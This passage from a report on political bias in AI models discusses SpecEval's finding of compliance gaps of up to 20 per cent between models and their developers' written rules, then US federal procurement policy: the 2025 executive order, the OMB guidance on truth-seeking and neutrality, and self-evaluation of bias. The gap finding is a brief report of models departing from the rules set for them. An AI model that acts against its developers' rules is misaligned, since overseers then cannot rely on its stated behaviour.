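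Written rules are also an imperfect guide to what models do. *SpecEval* (2025) describes an automated test of 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' rules. The test generated prompts for each rule and used models to judge whether the answers complied. It found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. The test covers behaviour in general, so it does not show how often models break the rules on political or economic questions.

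### What the US government requires

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to language models federal agencies buy, not to the chatbots the public uses, although the same companies often sell both. The order sets out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

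The detailed guidance came in December from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees spending by federal agencies. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) explains that truth-seeking means models answer factual questions truthfully and prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". Models must also acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. On neutrality, GovCIO reports that developers must not intentionally build political or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless a user asks for them.

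The principle of truth-seeking implies using published evidence as the reference point, while neutrality is closest to taking no position. Together they resemble the divided standard, except that they do not require a model to describe the competing weights. Neither principle implies using the midpoint between parties or the administration's views. If an official asked a model whether a new tariff would raise general welfare, truth-seeking would require it to report that economists overwhelmingly expect the opposite, even if the president supported the tariff.

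The principles are less clear about the kind of lean that most studies of chat models describe. A model that picked up a preference for higher taxes from its training data, without anyone intending it, would not obviously break a rule against intentional bias. The order's examples don't help with economics either. Brookings criticises the order's definition of ideological bias as broad, and the concepts Brookings quotes from the order, such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, are all about race, sex or gender. A department that buys a model to summarise research on minimum wages therefore has only the general wording to guide it.

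Kraus (2025), in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump’s ‘Woke AI’ Executive Order*, describes the Office of Management and Budget's seven-page memo as a set of transparency requirements. Companies that want federal contracts have to measure their models' political bias and disclose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model’s political bias*. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* records that agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and that the memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff a letter on applying the two unbiased AI principles.

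Hickok (2026) objects that the memo lets companies evaluate their own models. Self-evaluation is a bigger problem when nobody has fixed a reference point, and Brookings knew of no shared industry benchmark for political bias. A company whose model answered "uncertain" on the "Buy American" item could report a market-oriented lean by comparing that answer with the public's, or an intervention-oriented lean by comparing it with economists'. Both reports would be accurate, but an agency could compare either with a rival's report only if it knew which reference point each company had used.
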